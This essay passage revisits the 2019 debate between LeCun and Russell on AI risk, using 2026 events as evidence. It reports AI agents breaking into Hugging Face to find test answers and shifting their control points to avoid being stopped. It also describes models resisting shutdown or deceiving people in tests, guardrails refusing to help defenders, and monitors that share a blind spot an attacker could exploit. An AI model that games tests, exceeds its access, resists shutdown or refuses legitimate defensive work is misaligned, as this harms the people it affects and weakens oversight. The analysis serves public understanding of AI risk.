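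| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that its own models were responsible |

In his October interview with Forlini, LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable." He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed poor design and oversight. He may well be right on both counts, but his description of the agents fits Russell's argument better than his own. Russell had always worried that a machine would do what it was asked by means that nobody wanted, and these models had been given a test that other people's servers were useful for solving.

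The explanation is also hard to reconcile with what LeCun wrote in 2019, that people clever enough to build superintelligent machines would not be so stupid as to leave out safeguards. In 2026 he told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. These laboratories build the most capable systems, so the ability to build a clever machine evidently does not guarantee the ability to confine it.

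Even so, people at Hugging Face did catch the intruder, though it took them two days. When the company disclosed the breach, it had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. This intruder was looking for test answers, and a two-day delay would matter more with one that was trying to do damage or copy itself elsewhere. The public didn't learn whose machine it was for another eight days. LeCun's method worked here as he expected, but the mistake was fairly harmless.

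### Could defensive AI contain a rogue system?

The same incident is useful evidence on a question the worried side never properly answered. In 2019 LeCun described his defensive AI as one of a list of escalating measures to use if the safeguards failed. Bengio noted in his summary that Russell "did not explicitly respond to this".

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system had driven an attack on the company from end to end, and that "we detected and dissected it largely with AI of our own". People alone might have struggled to do this, since the attack involved many thousands of separate actions. To this extent, LeCun's idea of using AI to defend against AI has worked in practice.

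But the defenders met a problem that LeCun had not mentioned. Commercial AI models refused to help them analyse the attack, because the models' guardrails could not distinguish investigating a break-in from committing one. The defenders had to switch to a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, which they could run on their own hardware, according to Noqta. The attacking models, meanwhile, were set up to refuse less often. LeCun can cite this to support his long-standing advice to publish AI models for anyone to use. It also shows that the two parts of his plan can conflict, since the safeguards on one company's AI hindered defence against another's.

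The episode does not test his claim that a specialised machine always beats a general one. Hugging Face used general models for at least part of the work, and nobody has published a comparison of the two sides' computing power. The intruders also weren't superintelligent or trying to outlast their pursuers at any cost.

Russell replied with a joke, but he could have pointed out that a system that could stop every rogue AI would need wide access to other people's computers and authority to shut things down, so a fault in it could do as much harm as the machines it guards against. Using several defenders reduces the danger only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose five monitors each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, all five will miss only one attack in 100,000. But if they were trained on similar data and share a blind spot that covers 2 per cent of attacks,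 at least one attack in 50 will get through however many similar monitors are added, and an attacker that knows the blind spot can use it every time.

### Does self-preservation need a built-in drive?

Nobody could test this question on a real machine when Elliot Olds and Russell raised it, but researchers now can. According to Particle.news' *Hinton Proposes AI with 'Maternal Instincts' to Safeguard Humanity*, Hinton supported his proposal to give AI maternal instincts by citing tests in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI had used manipulative tactics and resisted control. Tests of this kind have found that some models sometimes interfere with a shutdown or deceive people when their operators are about to do something that conflicts with a task or goal the models have been given.

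Critics accept that the models produced this behaviour but dispute what it means. Many of the situations were artificial and left a model few harmless ways to finish its task. *Lessons from a Chimp*, for example, attributes the shutdown results to conflicting instructions. The models may also have been imitating the frightened computers of science fiction.

These explanations lead to different predictions, so further tests can help to choose between them.

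| Explanation | If the instructions state clearly that shutdown comes first | If the task is already finished |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions were in conflict | Resistance stops | Resistance stops |
| The machine is protecting its task | Resistance continues, unless obedience is part of its goal | Resistance stops |
| The machine is imitating human writing | It depends on the role the machine is playing | Resistance may continue |

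In all three explanations, no developer set out to give these models a drive to survive, yet some of the models behaved at times as if they had one. That answers the question as Olds and Russell put it, because resistance to shutdown does not require anyone to build in a drive. How strong or common such resistance would be in a carefully designed machine remains open.

The Hugging Face break-in provides tentative evidence from outside the laboratory. Noqta reports that the attackers' control points moved automatically from one public service to another. This makes an intrusion harder to stop. Human hackers do the same, and the models could have learned it from them. Either way, the behaviour protected the operation, and the goal of solving a test was enough to produce it.

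LeCun has come close to granting the principle. In a discussion with the physicist Adam Brown, he defined emotions as the "anticipation of outcomes", according to The Decoder. On this view, a system that can predict whether an action will help or hinder its goal has something that works like an emotion. A planner that predicts a shutdown will hinder its goal would then have something that works like fear, even though its designers gave it only a goal and the ability to predict. LeCun's remaining defence is that guardrails will stop the planner from acting on this prediction.

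### Systems that did not exist in 2019

LeCun's complaint that the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels" had some force in 2019, when essentially no AI system was autonomous.

This is no longer true. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the July intrusion as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. LeCun still thinks language models plan badly, but he told Manyika that some systems, which he no longer counts as pure language models, produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. A machine that scores its options and picks the one with the highest score is a simple version of what Russell had described.

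LeCun is also trying to build the kind of machine whose absence he cited. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he listed what future AI needs, including the ability to plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective". A machine that searches for the best way to reach a target set by people is Russell's standard model with guardrails added. If LeCun's company succeeds, the arguments of 2019 will apply more directly to its machines than to today's chatbots, because an objective will guide the finished machines as well as their training.

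Russell was therefore right that people could reason about such systems in advance. It is less clear how much the early reasoning has helped. It predicted the type of failure seen in July 2026, in which an agent pursues an ordinary goal by unwelcome means. But the off-switch game and theorems about power contributed little to the safeguards involved, which were a sandbox and trained refusals. A weaker form of LeCun's point still holds, that engineers may learn most about controlling a machine once they have one to work on, though by then it is already running.

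### Handing over decisions

Tegmark's third route to disaster, in which organisations that rely on AI outcompete the rest, got the shortest replies of any argument in the Munk Debate. In November 2026, AI company leaders quarrelled over a version of it. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They expected people to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely rather than fight to keep it, and thought that in many cases people should do so.

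The argument for handing decisions over to AI begins with self-driving cars. If statistics show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do, people should drive less or not at all. Once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it make those decisions would also lead to deaths. Mills collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that are in line with this argument. Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" we really want to turn decisions over to AI. He also imagined research groups in which AI systems give orders to human scientists, and an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward. But he also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

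Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

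Amodei rejects letting AI govern but has a "mixed" view of letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, adds that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, sided with Amodei against the slogans of rival executives. Amodei accused these rivals of talking about "human control" while building the same products as everyone else.

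All of them reject a decision to hand over power. Nobody makes such a decision in Tegmark's story, so their statements do not answer him. Suppose each official in a ministry must approve or block 1,000 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than 29 seconds for each. Ten of the recommendations are bad. An official who spots half of the bad ones but wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the good ones prevents five mistakes and makes about 20. Unless approving a bad recommendation does more than four times as much harm as blocking a good one, the ministry gets better results by telling the official to approve everything. Officials still sign every document, and the AI has completed only tasks, but the ministry now does what the AI recommends.

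Competition also discourages human checks, because a company that checks every decision will be slower than one that does not. The faster company can use its profits to lobby against laws that require checking. A state funded by taxes from AI companies rather than on wages depends less on its citizens' work, and may have less reason to listen to them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, fears that in five to twenty years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. A formal right to overrule the machines would then help little, because people would not know when to use it.

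Amodei did accept limits. He thought companies may need to slow or stop some uses of AI so that people can adapt to losing jobs, and that AI should not build the next generation of AI without meaningful human supervision. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic had said in September that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code and was speeding up work on the next model. People still supervise this work, but it is one of the areas where checking every decision takes a company the most time.

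The dispute also divides people who were previously on the same side. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, told Mills that the expectation of a handover is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". He added that not everyone who expects one thinks it is good. If he is right, some of the people who worry most about machines seizing power also expect humans to hand it to them.

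### How probable, and on what evidence?

The worried side's weakest answer was to Mitchell's demand for evidence. Showing that the risk is above zero is not enough, and improvement in AI is not by itself evidence of danger. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, had already advised participants in the 2019 debate to argue about probabilities.

The sceptics have not supplied a better-founded estimate. LeCun said in July 2025 that the chance of AI causing harm was extremely small and comparable to that of a jetliner accident. In Seoul he went further and claimed that, with proper safety standards, AI is safer to develop than jets. Thompson objected that governments regulate aviation strictly and AI hardly at all. Another objection is that we know the risk of flying from an enormous number of flights. If 30 million flights passed without a crash, we could be fairly confident that the crash rate was below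 one in ten million. Three years of AI agents without a catastrophe provide very little evidence by comparison. Even if the chance of catastrophe were 60 per cent a year, three years would still pass without one about one time in 16.

One way to follow Turner's advice is to split the question into steps and estimate how likely each is, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The figures here are invented.

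| Step | A sceptic | A worried person |
|---|---|---|
| People build agents more capable than themselves | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The agents' goals differ from ours in a dangerous way | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| People do not catch the failure in time | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.00045 | 0.18 |

The two people agree completely on the first step, but their final figures differ by a factor of 400. LeCun and Bengio are in a similar position. LeCun told Thompson he had no doubt that machines will match or surpass people in nearly all domains, possibly within a decade. Evidence from tests and incidents bears mainly on the other steps. The break-in of July 2026 counts against very low figures for present systems because, on a small scale, an agent pursued its task in an unwanted way and a safeguard failed. People then caught the failure. That step matters most for extinction, but an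 incident with a harmless intruder gives the least information about it.

Some of the debaters still discuss motives instead. Mitchell suggested in 2023 that warnings of extinction were "great marketing" for AI companies, while LeCun told Forlini in 2026 that they were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The two remarks contradict each other about the effect on sales, and neither helps anyone estimate the risk. Bengio is no less worried than before. He told CBS News in November 2026 that "we're racing towards huge dangers", a few weeks after LeCun, speaking in Seoul, had dismissed AI domination as science fiction.
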